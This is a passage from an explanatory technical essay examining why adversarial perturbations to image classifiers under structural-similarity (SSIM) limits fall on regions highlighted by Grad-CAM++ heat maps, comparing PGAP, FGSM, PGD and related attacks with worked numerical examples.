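# Why adversarial perturbations constrained by perceptual similarity can fall on the image regions a classifier uses

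## Adversarial perturbations, structural similarity and heat maps

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model give a wrong output. For image classifiers, which assign pictures labels such as "panda" or "boat", the change is often too faint for a person to notice. The change has to be limited in some way, because otherwise the easiest way to change the label from "panda" to "boat" would be to paste in a boat. Most methods limit the change by its size in pixel values. A few instead require the new picture to keep the local brightness, contrast and pattern of the original, which they usually measure with the structural similarity index (SSIM).

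The choice of limit seems to affect where an adversarial perturbation changes the image. Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021), in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, reported that changes under a structural similarity (SSIM) limit were concentrated in the regions that mattered most to the classifier, whereas changes under a limit on the size of pixel changes spread over much more of the image. This is puzzling because SSIM compares two images without using a classifier. The attack does use the classifier's gradient, but so do attacks that limit the size of pixel changes, and their changes reportedly fall elsewhere.

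There are at least four possible explanations for why these perturbations fall on the regions a classifier uses. A limit on structural change may steer the perturbation towards meaningful parts of the image. The steering may instead come from a limit on how far the perturbation moves the network's internal activity. The gradient and local contrast may together determine the location, regardless of what the region means. Or the scores researchers use to measure overlap may produce much of the effect. Choosing among these explanations requires knowing what the attack, the similarity score and the heat map each compute.

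### How an attack chooses its changes

A classifier's loss is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss. An attack leaves the network alone and adjusts the picture to raise it. If $x$ is the original picture, $y$ its correct label and $x'$ the altered picture, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{x'} \; L(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le \epsilon,$$

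where $d$ is some measure of how far apart the two pictures are and $\epsilon$ is the limit. The loss of a deep network is a very complicated function of the pixels, so most attacks replace it with a straight-line approximation around the original:

$$L(x + \delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i \delta_i g_i .$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$, and $g_i$ is the input gradient at that pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter. The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker looks for the permitted change with the largest sum $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$. In this linearised problem, the best change depends on the classifier only through $g$ and on how the picture looks only through the limit.

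A four-pixel example shows how much the limit matters. Suppose the gradient is 9, −3, 3 and 1. One attacker may change each pixel by at most 2 grey levels (an L-infinity limit). Another may make any change whose Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares, is at most 4 (an L2 limit).

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 9 | −3 | 3 | 1 | |
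| Best step, L-infinity limit of 2 | +2 | −2 | +2 | +2 | 32 |
| Best step, L2 limit of 4 | +3.6 | −1.2 | +1.2 | +0.4 | 40 |

Both steps have a Euclidean length of 4. The L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker gains nothing by changing any pixel less than the limit allows. Every pixel therefore changes by the full 2 levels, and the gradient determines only the direction. Pixel 4 changes as much as pixel 1, but its change helps the attack only a ninth as much. The L2 limit applies to all the pixels together, and the most effective step changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient. Pixel 1 then accounts for 81% of the squared length.

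So a one-step L-infinity attack changes every pixel whose gradient is not exactly zero, whatever the image shows. The perturbation spreads over the whole image because the limit applies to each pixel separately, and this spread is not evidence about the classifier. An L2 attack is a more informative comparison for a structural attack because it can also concentrate its changes in particular regions.

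Three methods that limit the size of pixel changes recur in this literature. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the L-infinity step above, $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) presents the fast gradient method (FGM) as its L2 counterpart, $x' = x + \epsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient at each and moving the picture back to the nearest permitted one whenever a step exceeds the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made it the standard strong attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) still counts FGSM and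 PGD among the typical attacks, and describes PGD as starting from a random point near the original.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of such small steps to the number of pixels. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, an L-infinity step of $\epsilon$ can shift the output by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs, while no single input changes by more than $\epsilon$. Zhang and Li (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, give an example with ten inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and a total score of −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 5% for the class in question. Moving every input by 0.5 in the helpful direction raises the score by 5 to +2, and the probability to 88%. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so with weights of the same average size, a much smaller step would produce the same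 shift.

The straight-line approximation has limits. When Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with full access to the network, one-step FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of images and its iterated version succeeded on all of them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which counts against Goodfellow's explanation even though the attack works. Mądry and colleagues also found that perturbations aligned less with the original gradient as they grew. The gradient at the original image therefore determines exactly where a one-step attack puts its changes, but only roughly indicates where a long iterated attack will put them.

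### What structural similarity measures

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed SSIM because pixel-by-pixel error is a poor measure of how bad a picture looks. They distorted a photograph of a boat in several ways and tuned each distortion to the same mean squared error, 210. Making the picture uniformly brighter barely changed how it looked, and its SSIM was 0.99. Heavy JPEG compression ruined the fine detail, and the SSIM of that version was 0.69.

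The score compares two patches, $x$ and $y$, taken from the same place in two pictures. It needs the mean grey value of each patch ($\mu_x$, $\mu_y$), the variance of each ($\sigma_x^2$, $\sigma_y^2$), which measures contrast, and the covariance between them ($\sigma_{xy}$), which measures whether they are light and dark in the same places. In the usual form it is a product of two terms:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = S_1 \times S_2, \quad \text{where} \quad S_1 = \frac{C_1 + 2\mu_x\mu_y}{C_1 + \mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2} \quad \text{and} \quad S_2 = \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{xy}}{C_2 + \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2} .$$

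$S_1$ compares brightness, while $S_2$ compares contrast and pattern together. Identical patches score 1, and patches with opposite patterns can score below zero. The constants keep the denominators from approaching zero when patches are nearly black or nearly flat. For grey values from 0 to 255, the usual choices are $C_1 = (0.01 \times 255)^2 \approx 6.5$ and $C_2 = (0.03 \times 255)^2 \approx 58.5$. Wang and colleagues called these values "somewhat arbitrary" and found that the results changed little when they varied them.

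Take a patch of four pixels with values 100, 140, 100 and 140, and weight the pixels equally. Its mean is 120 and its variance is 400. Now add 6 to the first two pixels and subtract 6 from the last two, which gives 106, 146, 94 and 134. The mean is still 120, so $S_1 = 1$. The new variance is 436 and the covariance is 400, so

$$S_2 = \frac{2 \times 400 + 58.5}{400 + 436 + 58.5} = \frac{858.5}{894.5} \approx 0.960 .$$

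If the attacker instead adds 6 to all four pixels, each pixel moves as far as before, so the L-infinity size (6) and the L2 size (12) are the same. But the pattern is intact, so $S_2 = 1$, and $S_1$ falls only to 0.999. Limits on the size of pixel changes treat the two perturbations as equally large, while a structural limit treats the second as almost no change.

The starting patch matters as well. Apply the first change, with its two pluses and two minuses, to a nearly flat patch of 118, 122, 118 and 122. The variance goes from 4 to 40, the covariance is 4, and $S_2$ comes out at $66.5 / 102.5 \approx 0.649$. The same change that cost 0.04 in the contrasty patch costs 0.35 here. A little algebra shows why:

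$$1 - S_2 = \frac{\text{variance of the change}}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2} .$$

The numerator is 36 in both patches, but the denominator is almost nine times larger in the high-contrast one. Wang and colleagues designed the measure this way to imitate how strong contrast hides small disturbances from the human eye. The constant $C_2$ weakens the effect; without it, the flat patch would have scored 0.18.

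To score a whole picture, Wang and colleagues slide a window of 11 by 11 pixels across it and compute the score at each position, giving the most weight to pixels near the window's centre. The resulting grid of scores is the SSIM map, and its average is the SSIM of the picture. A common Python library still uses this procedure, as *Image Thresholding* (2026) describes. The map is slightly blurred because a change to one pixel affects every window that contains it, up to 121 of them, so the map can show a difference where no pixel changed.

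It is debatable how well these similarity scores track human perception. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) collects cases where SSIM goes wrong. Hardly anyone could tell white from a grey two levels darker, or black from a grey two levels lighter, but the first pair scores almost 1 and the second only about 0.62. A plain mid-grey and a fine black-and-white checkerboard can look the same from a distance but score 0.0036. In this literature, "perceptually similar" therefore means similar according to SSIM or another score the researchers chose, and only sometimes means similar to a human viewer.

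Even so, SSIM captures differences that pixel distances miss. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, show two altered versions of a handwritten 3 that are almost equally far from the original by three pixel measures. Their L2 distances, for instance, are 2.69 and 2.67. The version with an SSIM of 0.39 is close to unreadable, while the one with 0.58 is still plainly a 3. To use SSIM as a constraint, they and Pochimireddy's team both set separate minimum values for $S_1$ and $S_2$, because each term is easier to optimise than the product. This changes only the set of permitted images, and the gradient stays in the problem.

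### How a heat map marks regions

To find the regions that matter to a classifier, researchers mostly use saliency maps, which are heat maps that estimate how much each part of a picture contributes to the classifier's output. The kind discussed here works on convolutional networks, which process a picture in layers. Each layer produces a stack of feature maps, small grids whose values are high where the picture contains a certain pattern. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and late layers respond to things like fur or wheels.

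*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced the simplest version, the class activation map. It applies to networks that average each of their last feature maps down to a single number and then add up those numbers, with weights, to get the score for a class. Since the score is a weighted sum of averages, one can apply the same weights to the maps before averaging them and see which places the score came from:

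$$M_{ij} = \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij},$$

where $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $w_k$ is that map's weight for the class.

Many networks do not end in this convenient way. A method called Grad-CAM gets around the problem by estimating the weights from gradients: it asks how much the class score $Y$ would rise if the values in feature map $k$ rose, and averages the answer over the map's cells. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, replaced the plain average with a weighted sum that counts only positive gradients:

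$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha^k_{ij} \, \max\!\left(0, \frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right).$$

As before, the method then adds up the weighted feature maps, sets negative totals to zero, rescales the result to between 0 and 1, and enlarges it to the size of the picture.

The coefficients $\alpha$ are meant to keep small objects visible in the heat map. Chattopadhyay and colleagues imagine three feature maps of 80 cells each, in which an object's parts activate 15, 4 and 2 cells, with a gradient of 1 in every active cell. Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller parts barely show in the heat map. Suitable coefficients would give all three maps the same weight. However, Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, computed the coefficients for 10,000 images with the formula that most software uses and found nearly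 all of them close to one half. Constant coefficients would leave the weights in the example at a ratio of 15 to 4 to 2, so in practice Grad-CAM++ is, for most images, Grad-CAM without the negative gradients.

These maps are coarse because they start from a small grid. A network that takes 224 by 224 pixel images commonly ends in feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging the grid smooths the edges of the blocks without adding detail. Such a heat map can locate the evidence in the left half of a dog, but it cannot separate the dog's eye from the fur around it. An adversarial perturbation can vary from one pixel to the next.

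Researchers get a region with a definite edge from a heat map by keeping only the pixels above a chosen value. Pochimireddy and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75. The pixels they kept are in the top quarter of the map's range of values, but may cover far less than a quarter of the image. Researchers disagree about whether the hottest part of such a map is the part of the image a classifier uses.

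### Scoring the overlap

One can count the overlap between the changed pixels and the reference region from the heat map. For example, in a picture of 10 by 10 cells, the reference region might cover 20 cells, and an attack might change 10 cells, 6 of them inside the region.

Precision is the share of changed cells that lie inside the region, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Recall is the share of the region's cells that the attack changed, here 6 out of 20, or 30%. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of cells that are both changed and inside the region, divided by the number that are either, here 6 / (10 + 20 − 6) = 6/24, or 25%. The base rate is the precision that randomly placed changes would reach on average, which equals the share of the picture that the region covers, here 20%.

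| What the attack changes | Cells inside the region | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cells, mostly in the region | 6 | 60% | 30% | 25% |
| 10 cells at random | about 2 | 20% | 10% | 7% |
| All 100 cells | 20 | 20% | 100% | 20% |

The attack that changes the whole image gets perfect recall without being aimed at the region, a weakness that Pochimireddy and colleagues point out. Its IoU is also not far below that of the attack that is aimed at the region. Precision distinguishes the two much better, but it has to be compared with the base rate, which is the share of the image the region covers. Here the region covers 20% of the image, so the aimed attack's precision of 60% is three times what chance would give. If the region covered 60% of the image, the same precision would be no better than chance.

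Counting the changed pixels requires a definition of "changed", because an L-infinity attack alters practically every pixel, if only by a grey level or two. Pochimireddy and colleagues counted a pixel as changed when its value in the SSIM map fell more than a chosen threshold below 1. Their precision is therefore a share of the places where local similarity dropped noticeably, and it depends only indirectly on how many grey levels each pixel moved.

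### Three meanings of "important"

Papers on this subject often describe the regions where perturbations concentrate as semantically important, significant or meaningful. These terms can refer to at least three different parts of an image.

The important region of an image may mean the area the object occupies. A person can draw a box around a boat or trace its outline, and the result doesn't depend on the classifier being studied. It may also mean the places where people look, which an eye tracker can record. Viewers of a harbour scene may spend most of their time on a face at the rail and hardly glance at the hull. Wang and colleagues mention that some textures attract the eye more than others and that the SSIM map could be weighted accordingly, but they weighted every position equally, so ordinary SSIM counts a patch of empty sky as much as a face.

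The third candidate is the part of the image that the classifier's decision depends on. Finding it requires an intervention, such as covering or altering a region and checking whether the output changes. A classifier that has learned to recognise boats by the surrounding water depends on the water, even though it is not part of the boat and viewers are not looking at it.

The three often coincide in ordinary photographs, which makes them easy to confuse, but they can differ greatly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it made 1.6% errors. They could calculate the most damaging L-infinity perturbation exactly because the model was linear. It raised the error rate to 99%, yet to a human eye it looked unrelated to the difference between a 3 and a 7. The Grad-CAM++ paper points out that researchers often judge heat maps by how well they match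 a box drawn around the object, but a good match need not reflect what drove the network's decision.

The SSIM result is puzzling because of a claim about the third meaning. Pochimireddy and colleagues ask whether perturbations change the regions that are important for classification, and they use Grad-CAM++ to find those regions. But some of their supporting observations only show that the changes are where the object is. On handwritten digits, for example, they note that the changes fall in and around the digit. A further test is needed to show whether the classifier depends on those pixels.

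## The view that a structural similarity constraint directs changes to meaningful regions

Pochimireddy and colleagues asked whether changes too faint to notice also fall on the parts of an image that matter for classification. They thought earlier attacks could not settle this because limiting pixel distance is a poor way to limit visibility, so they used a limit based on structural similarity (SSIM) instead and looked at where the changes went. They concluded that perturbations under an SSIM limit seem to change only the regions significant for classification, or at least do so much more than norm-bounded attacks, which limit the size of pixel changes.

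This conclusion is plausible because the new attack uses the same linear approximation of the loss as the norm-bounded attacks. If the constraint is the main difference between two attacks, it is the likely reason their changes fall in different places.

### Turning SSIM into a usable limit

The direct approach would be to search all the pictures whose SSIM with the original is at least $1 - \epsilon^2$ and take the one with the highest approximate loss, but this set of pictures is not convex. A set is convex when the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. A solver can reliably maximise a linear objective over a convex set, but over a non-convex set it can get stuck at a picture that is the best only among similar pictures.

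Pochimireddy and colleagues get around this by limiting $S_1$ (brightness) and $S_2$ (contrast and pattern) separately. They turn each factor into a distance,

$$d_1 = \sqrt{1 - S_1} \quad \text{and} \quad d_2 = \sqrt{1 - S_2},$$

and use the identity

$$1 - \mathrm{SSIM} = d_1^2 + d_2^2 - d_1^2 d_2^2 .$$

When both distances are small, the last term hardly matters. With $d_1 = 0.05$ and $d_2 = 0.11$, it amounts to 0.00003 out of a total of about 0.0146. Two separate limits are therefore almost as good as one limit on the product, and the attacker's problem becomes

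$$\max_{x'} \; \sum_i x'_i g_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad S_1(x, x') \ge 1 - \epsilon_1^2 \quad \text{and} \quad S_2(x, x') \ge 1 - \epsilon_2^2 .$$

The first limit applies only to the mean grey value. If the original has a mean of 120, an $\epsilon_1$ of 0.05 lets the mean move roughly 8 grey levels either way. The second limit confines the contrast and pattern of the new picture to a ball in the space of possible pictures. Both limits define convex sets, so standard solvers can handle the problem.

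### Fixing the brightness

The next simplification is based on an experiment with one image. Pochimireddy and colleagues took a handwritten 4 from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of digits, and a network that labels about 99% of the test digits correctly. They solved the problem for a grid of values of $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$. Loosening the limit on contrast and pattern affected the predicted label and the SSIM of the result much more than loosening the limit on brightness did.

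They checked this with dual variables. Each limit in an optimisation problem has a dual variable, which measures how fast the best achievable result improves as the limit loosens. For this digit, the dual variable of the brightness limit was about 145 times smaller than that of the other limit, so loosening the brightness limit slightly would barely have helped the attacker.

They therefore set $\epsilon_1$ to zero, which they describe as effectively removing the first constraint. That description is slightly misleading. Setting the tolerance to zero removes a parameter but makes the constraint as strict as it can be, because the altered picture must have exactly the same mean brightness as the original. One digit is weak evidence for a rule that they went on to use more widely, but the simplification probably restricts the attacker very little. An MNIST image can change in 784 independent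 ways, one for each pixel, and fixing the mean rules out only one of them.

### The loop and the fast version

The resulting method is called perceptually guided adversarial perturbation (PGAP). A single solution may fail to change the label, because the straight-line approximation becomes less accurate away from the original picture. PGAP therefore works in rounds:

1. Compute the input gradient at the current picture.
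2. Find the best picture that has the same mean brightness and satisfies the limit on $S_2$.
3. Stop if the classifier's label has changed. Otherwise, go back to the first step with the new picture.

In PGAP, Pochimireddy and colleagues re-centre the limit in each round, so it applies to the difference between the new picture and the previous one. The total change can therefore exceed the nominal limit. PGD avoids this by always measuring from the original. Because $d_2$ satisfies the triangle inequality, the distance from the original after $k$ rounds of PGAP is at most $k\epsilon_2$. With $\epsilon_2 = 0.11$, $S_2$ is guaranteed to be at least 0.988 after one round, but only at least 0.891 after three.

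This may explain a small discrepancy in the paper. For the handwritten 4, the limits of $\epsilon_1 = 0.05$ and $\epsilon_2 = 0.11$ would guarantee an SSIM of about 0.985 after one round, but the published adversarial version has an SSIM of 0.95. The discrepancy may also arise because the reported score averages over small windows, while the limit applies to the whole image.

PGAP is too slow for large photographs because each round requires a solver. Pochimireddy and colleagues therefore derived an approximation, Faster PGAP (FPGAP), by relaxing the brightness condition and combining it with the condition on contrast and pattern. A formula then computes the next picture directly from the gradient and the current picture, much as in the fast gradient methods. The main experiment used only FPGAP, so its results should be read knowing that the mean brightness was no longer held exactly fixed.

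### The ImageNet experiment

Pochimireddy and colleagues attacked MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network, using FPGAP and four norm-bounded attacks on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They compared two regions in each photograph. The perturbed region contained the pixels whose local similarity, given by the SSIM map, was below 0.89. The reference region was the part of the Grad-CAM++ heat map above 0.75.

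FPGAP had a precision of 0.358, compared with 0.133 to 0.198 for the norm-bounded attacks. That is 1.8 to 2.7 times as high, which Pochimireddy and colleagues round to a factor of two to three.

This large difference supports their comparative claim that the SSIM-limited changes overlapped more with the heat map than the others did. It does not support the stronger claim that the perturbations change *only* the regions significant for classification, since about 64% of the pixels that FPGAP perturbed were outside the reference region. The difference in precision also does not show on its own that the constraint caused it, because precision depends on how many pixels count as perturbed as well as on where they are.

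Pochimireddy and colleagues also report that their method had a much higher fooling rate (the share of images whose label changes) than similar methods at the same average SSIM. This makes it less likely that the changes gathered in the highlighted regions only because the attack was weak. But the fooling rate measures the effect of the whole perturbation, so it could be just as high even if the changes outside the highlighted regions were mainly responsible for changing the labels.

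The paper also includes difference maps, which show where the altered picture differs from the original, for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Pochimireddy and colleagues note that on MNIST, PGD under an L2 limit also concentrates its changes around the digit when it runs for more iterations. This counts against the view that structural similarity is responsible, because an L2 limit does not measure structure. At least on MNIST, repeated gradient steps under a limit that lets the attacker concentrate its changes seem enough to produce a similar pattern. The structural limit might still produce it sooner or more strongly.

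### The proposed explanation

Pochimireddy and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for where the changes gather. The SSIM constraint may rule out changes that would disturb the picture's structure without much benefit to the attacker. The gradient, which carries the information about the classifier, may then direct the remaining changes towards the places where the classifier is sensitive. None of their experiments tests this hypothesis.

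A small calculation shows how the two parts could interact. Suppose the four-pixel patch with values 100, 140, 100 and 140 is a complete picture, with the gradient of 9, −3, 3 and 1 from the earlier example. The mean is fixed, and $S_2$ must be at least 0.988, which corresponds to $\epsilon_2 = 0.11$. The table compares the best step under these limits with an L2 step of the same Euclidean length, about 6.1.

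| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 100 | 140 | 100 | 140 | |
| Input gradient | 9 | −3 | 3 | 1 | |
| L2 step | +5.50 | −1.83 | +1.83 | +0.61 | 61 |
| PGAP step | +4.64 | −3.89 | +0.13 | −0.88 | 53 |

The L2 step follows the gradient exactly, so pixels 2 and 3 change by the same amount in opposite directions. PGAP cannot raise the mean, so it has to offset any brightening by darkening other pixels. Each pixel's change therefore depends on how far its gradient lies from the average, which is 2.5. Pixel 3 is close to the average and barely changes. Pixel 4 gets darker, even though this lowers the loss slightly, because it allows pixel 1 to get brighter. The constraint has changed how the attack distributes its changes across the image, as the hypothesis requires, without using any information about what the picture shows.

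However, this example probably exaggerates the effect. In a large photograph, positive and negative gradients largely cancel, so their average is close to zero and holding the image's mean constant changes little. The limit on $S_2$ would then have to be the main constraint directing changes to particular regions.

It is harder for the hypothesis to explain why the narrowing should favour the classifier's regions in particular. Neither the gradient, which every attack in the comparison used, nor SSIM can explain this alone. The two could still produce the effect together if the regions the classifier uses tend to have some visual property that SSIM responds to. If that property is strong local contrast, an obvious candidate, then the constraint would be directing changes to high-contrast regions. These might coincide with the meaningful regions for a boat against a clear sky, but not for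 a boat on choppy water.

Two fairly simple experiments could test this view. The first would keep the SSIM constraint but replace the gradient with random numbers. If the perturbed pixels still overlapped with the heat map more than expected by chance, the classifier's gradient would not be necessary for the overlap. The second would run an L2 attack with the same number of rounds and the same total length of change as FPGAP, and score both in the same way. If the L2 attack overlapped with the heat map just as much, structural similarity would explain little of the overlap.

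### An earlier attack with the same constraint

Hameed and György had based an attack on the same split of SSIM into $S_1$ and $S_2$ a few months earlier. But they wanted stronger attacks that left the picture recognisable, and they did not study where the changes fell.

Hameed and György add the constraints to the loss as penalties, an approach known as a Lagrangian formulation, instead of solving a convex problem in each round. The weight on each penalty grows while the picture violates that constraint and shrinks, but never below zero, once the picture satisfies it. The attack adjusts the picture and the weights together over many small gradient steps. Pochimireddy and colleagues count the speed of their closed-form version as an advantage over this approach, because it made experiments on ImageNet practical. Hameed and György used MNIST and CIFAR-10, and limited their CIFAR-10 comparison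 to 1,000 test images to save computation.

They tested the attack on networks trained to resist attacks, mostly by including adversarial images in the training data. On the MNIST network, PGD succeeded on only 7% of the images, while the SSIM attack succeeded on nearly all of them. However, PGD had to stay within the L-infinity limit used in the network's training, whereas the SSIM attack had no limit on how much it could change each pixel. A fairer comparison is with the elastic net attack, which penalises the total size of the pixel changes without setting a hard limit. On the CIFAR-10 network that best resisted PGD, the SSIM attack's success rate was 10% higher than the elastic net's when the altered image had to have an SSIM of at least 0.8, and 20% higher when the minimum was 0.9.

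One part of this work supports the first half of the hypothesis, that a structural constraint changes which perturbation an attack produces even when its size stays almost the same. Hameed and György produced the more legible of the two altered 3s with a version of their attack that starts from the elastic net's perturbation and then improves its SSIM. The total absolute change fell only from 10.95 to 10.88, and the largest single change from 1.0 to 0.99, on a scale where 1 is the full range from black to white. Yet the digit became readable again, and the classifier's wrong answer changed from 9 to 8. This comparison does not show whether the constraint moved the changes towards the pixels that the classifier relied on. A location score on these images could have shown whether the pattern in the ImageNet experiment follows from the SSIM constraint in general or from particular features of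 FPGAP, such as the relaxed brightness condition and the drifting limit.

Hameed and György also found visible modifications in some CIFAR-10 images with an SSIM of 0.95 or more, so perturbations that keep SSIM high are not always imperceptible.

### Evidence from other attacks

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the ImageNet experiment, either with FPGAP or with another SSIM-limited attack and the same scores. Several other studies are relevant to the explanation because they separate structural similarity from location in other ways.

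Some attacks concentrate their changes on meaningful regions without a structural similarity constraint. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) compared perturbations with class activation maps two years before the SSIM experiment, using an interpretability score that measures how closely a perturbation is associated with the most discriminative region of the map. A structured attack tended to change local, semantically meaningful regions, while the iterated version of FGSM changed every pixel, which the paper attributes to that attack's use of the gradient's sign. The contrast looks much like the one Pochimireddy's team later reported.

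*SAIF* (2022) presents a sparse attack, which limits how many pixels may change. In its location test on ResNet50, each pixel could change by as much as the full range of allowed values, so there was effectively no limit on the size of each change. The paper scores location against hand-drawn boxes around the objects in ImageNet photographs, on the grounds that class activation maps fail in several known cases. SAIF had the highest location score of the attacks compared. When the attack was meant to make the network mistake one kind of animal for another, the changes were mainly on the face.

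SAIF's good match with the boxes shows that an attack can concentrate its changes on objects when it is merely limited to a few places, though it doesn't establish that SAIF found the region the classifier uses. A structural similarity limit may be one of several ways to make an attack choose a few places, in which case similarity to the original image would not be essential.

The connection may also run in the opposite direction, with changes on the object producing a high SSIM. *Object-Attentional Untargeted Adversarial Attack* (2022) uses separate software to locate the object, then attacks only the pixels inside it. Its altered pictures scored better on SSIM than those of the attack it builds on, although SSIM played no part in choosing the region. The paper's explanation is that brightness usually varies more sharply on objects than on a smooth background, and that small disturbances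 are harder to see where it does. This gives the structural view some support, because it suggests why a limit on SSIM might favour objects, but it also suggests that the reason has to do with texture. The software's mistakes show that the region it selects is not always the meaningful one. In one photograph, it included part of a bird's reflection, so the attack changed the reflection too.

*Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) complicates this view. Its method starts with a fixed total budget of pixel change and moves more of it to the locations it rates as important, with a parameter λ controlling the redistribution. The table gives the attack's success rate and the share of the total change that fell on the 10% of locations rated most important.

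| λ | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: share in top 10% | ImageNet: success | ImageNet: share in top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 10.7% | 24.0% | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 17.9% | 24.3% | 32.6% | 16.4% |
| 0.2 | 20.3% | 26.6% | 36.8% | 19.0% |
| 0.35 | 20.6% | 28.2% | 40.8% | 21.2% |

With λ at zero, the important locations received almost exactly the share of the change that an even spread would have given them. Moving more of the change there made the attack considerably more successful. The total change was no larger than in the comparison attacks, but the largest change to a single pixel was consistently larger, and visual similarity did not improve on the paper's measures. If changes to important regions automatically preserved a picture's appearance, one would expect the similarity scores to improve as the attack concentrated on those regions. Because the method does not optimise similarity,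 the results don't show where an SSIM-limited attack would put its changes, but they make it harder to assume that a limit on visible change will, by itself, lead an attack to the regions that matter most to a classifier.

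## The view that limiting changes inside the network directs them to objects

In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, Elliott, Law and Russell (2019) limit changes inside the classifier, whereas an SSIM limit applies only to the image. Their attack penalizes changes to the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They report that the remaining changes to the image concentrate on the object.

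This view arose from a puzzle about explanations. A counterfactual explanation accounts for a decision by giving the smallest change that would have altered it. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have granted it on £45,000. For an image classifier, the equivalent is the smallest change to a picture that alters its label, which is also what an adversarial attack searches for. Yet ordinary adversarial perturbations make poor explanations because they alter pixels all over the picture, whereas one would expect the smallest change that removes the label "bird" to alter the bird.

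Elliott and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary attacks to focus on objects to directions in which a small change to the input grows from layer to layer. An ordinary attack uses these directions because a small change in pixels then has a large effect. If a penalty discourages this, the attack has to change the label another way, which Elliott and colleagues think usually involves changing the object.

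### How a small change grows

Each layer of a network multiplies the previous layer's activations by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinear step. Where the nonlinear steps have little effect, a change grows by roughly the product of the growth factors at each layer. Over 14 layers, a change that grows by half at each layer ends up almost 300 times larger, while one that shrinks by a tenth at each layer ends up at less than a quarter of its original size. The same effect causes a problem in training called exploding gradients.

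Reasonable evidence suggests that adversarial perturbations exploit the growth of changes as they pass through a network. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) found that FGSM perturbations grew faster than random noise of the same size. In the network's third stage, the noise shrank, while the adversarial perturbations grew sharply towards the end, where they lined up closely with the direction that the stage's last unit amplified most.

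The growth is less regular than the steady exponential that the simple product suggests. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measured it layer by layer in 12 combinations of dataset and model, and found that a few transitions between layers often accounted for most of it. This pattern suits a penalty on selected layers.

A network also doesn't need growth to be vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues' account, in which many tiny pixel changes add up, works even for a linear model. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) supports it with a proof about networks with random weights. At a fixed depth, such networks have adversarial examples because they behave much like random linear functions. If the depth increases fast enough with the number of inputs, the network's output becomes almost constant and the adversarial examples disappear, the opposite of what one would expect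 if depth caused the vulnerability. Trained networks may behave differently.

None of these three studies shows that the directions of growth lie in the background. The view depends on this, because a penalty on growth moves changes towards the object only if growth is stronger elsewhere.

### The loss, term by term

The attack minimises

$$\big(M(x') - T\big)^2 + \lambda' \sum_{l} \lVert C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 .$$

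In the first term, $M$ is the margin, the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. The label changes once the margin falls below zero. $T$ is a negative target for the margin, which Elliott and colleagues usually set to −2. If the original margin is 5, this term starts at 49 and falls to zero when the margin reaches −2. The term rises again if the margin drops below −2, which penalizes overshooting.

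The second term, the perceptual loss, adds up the squared changes in all the activations $C^{(l)}(x)$ of each layer $l$ in a chosen set. The third term is the ordinary L2 penalty on pixel changes. The weights $\lambda'$ and $\lambda$ set how strongly each kind of change is penalised, and in most of the tests they were 10,000 and 1. Minimising this sum is equivalent to lowering the margin while keeping the picture within fixed distances of the original, one in pixels and one in activations. The limit on activation distance defines the "perceptual ball" of the title.

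A simplified case shows what the second term does. Suppose that an attack can change two groups of pixels, that the margin responds linearly, and that the groups affect separate activations. The best change to each group is then proportional to

$$\frac{g}{\lambda + \lambda' s^2},$$

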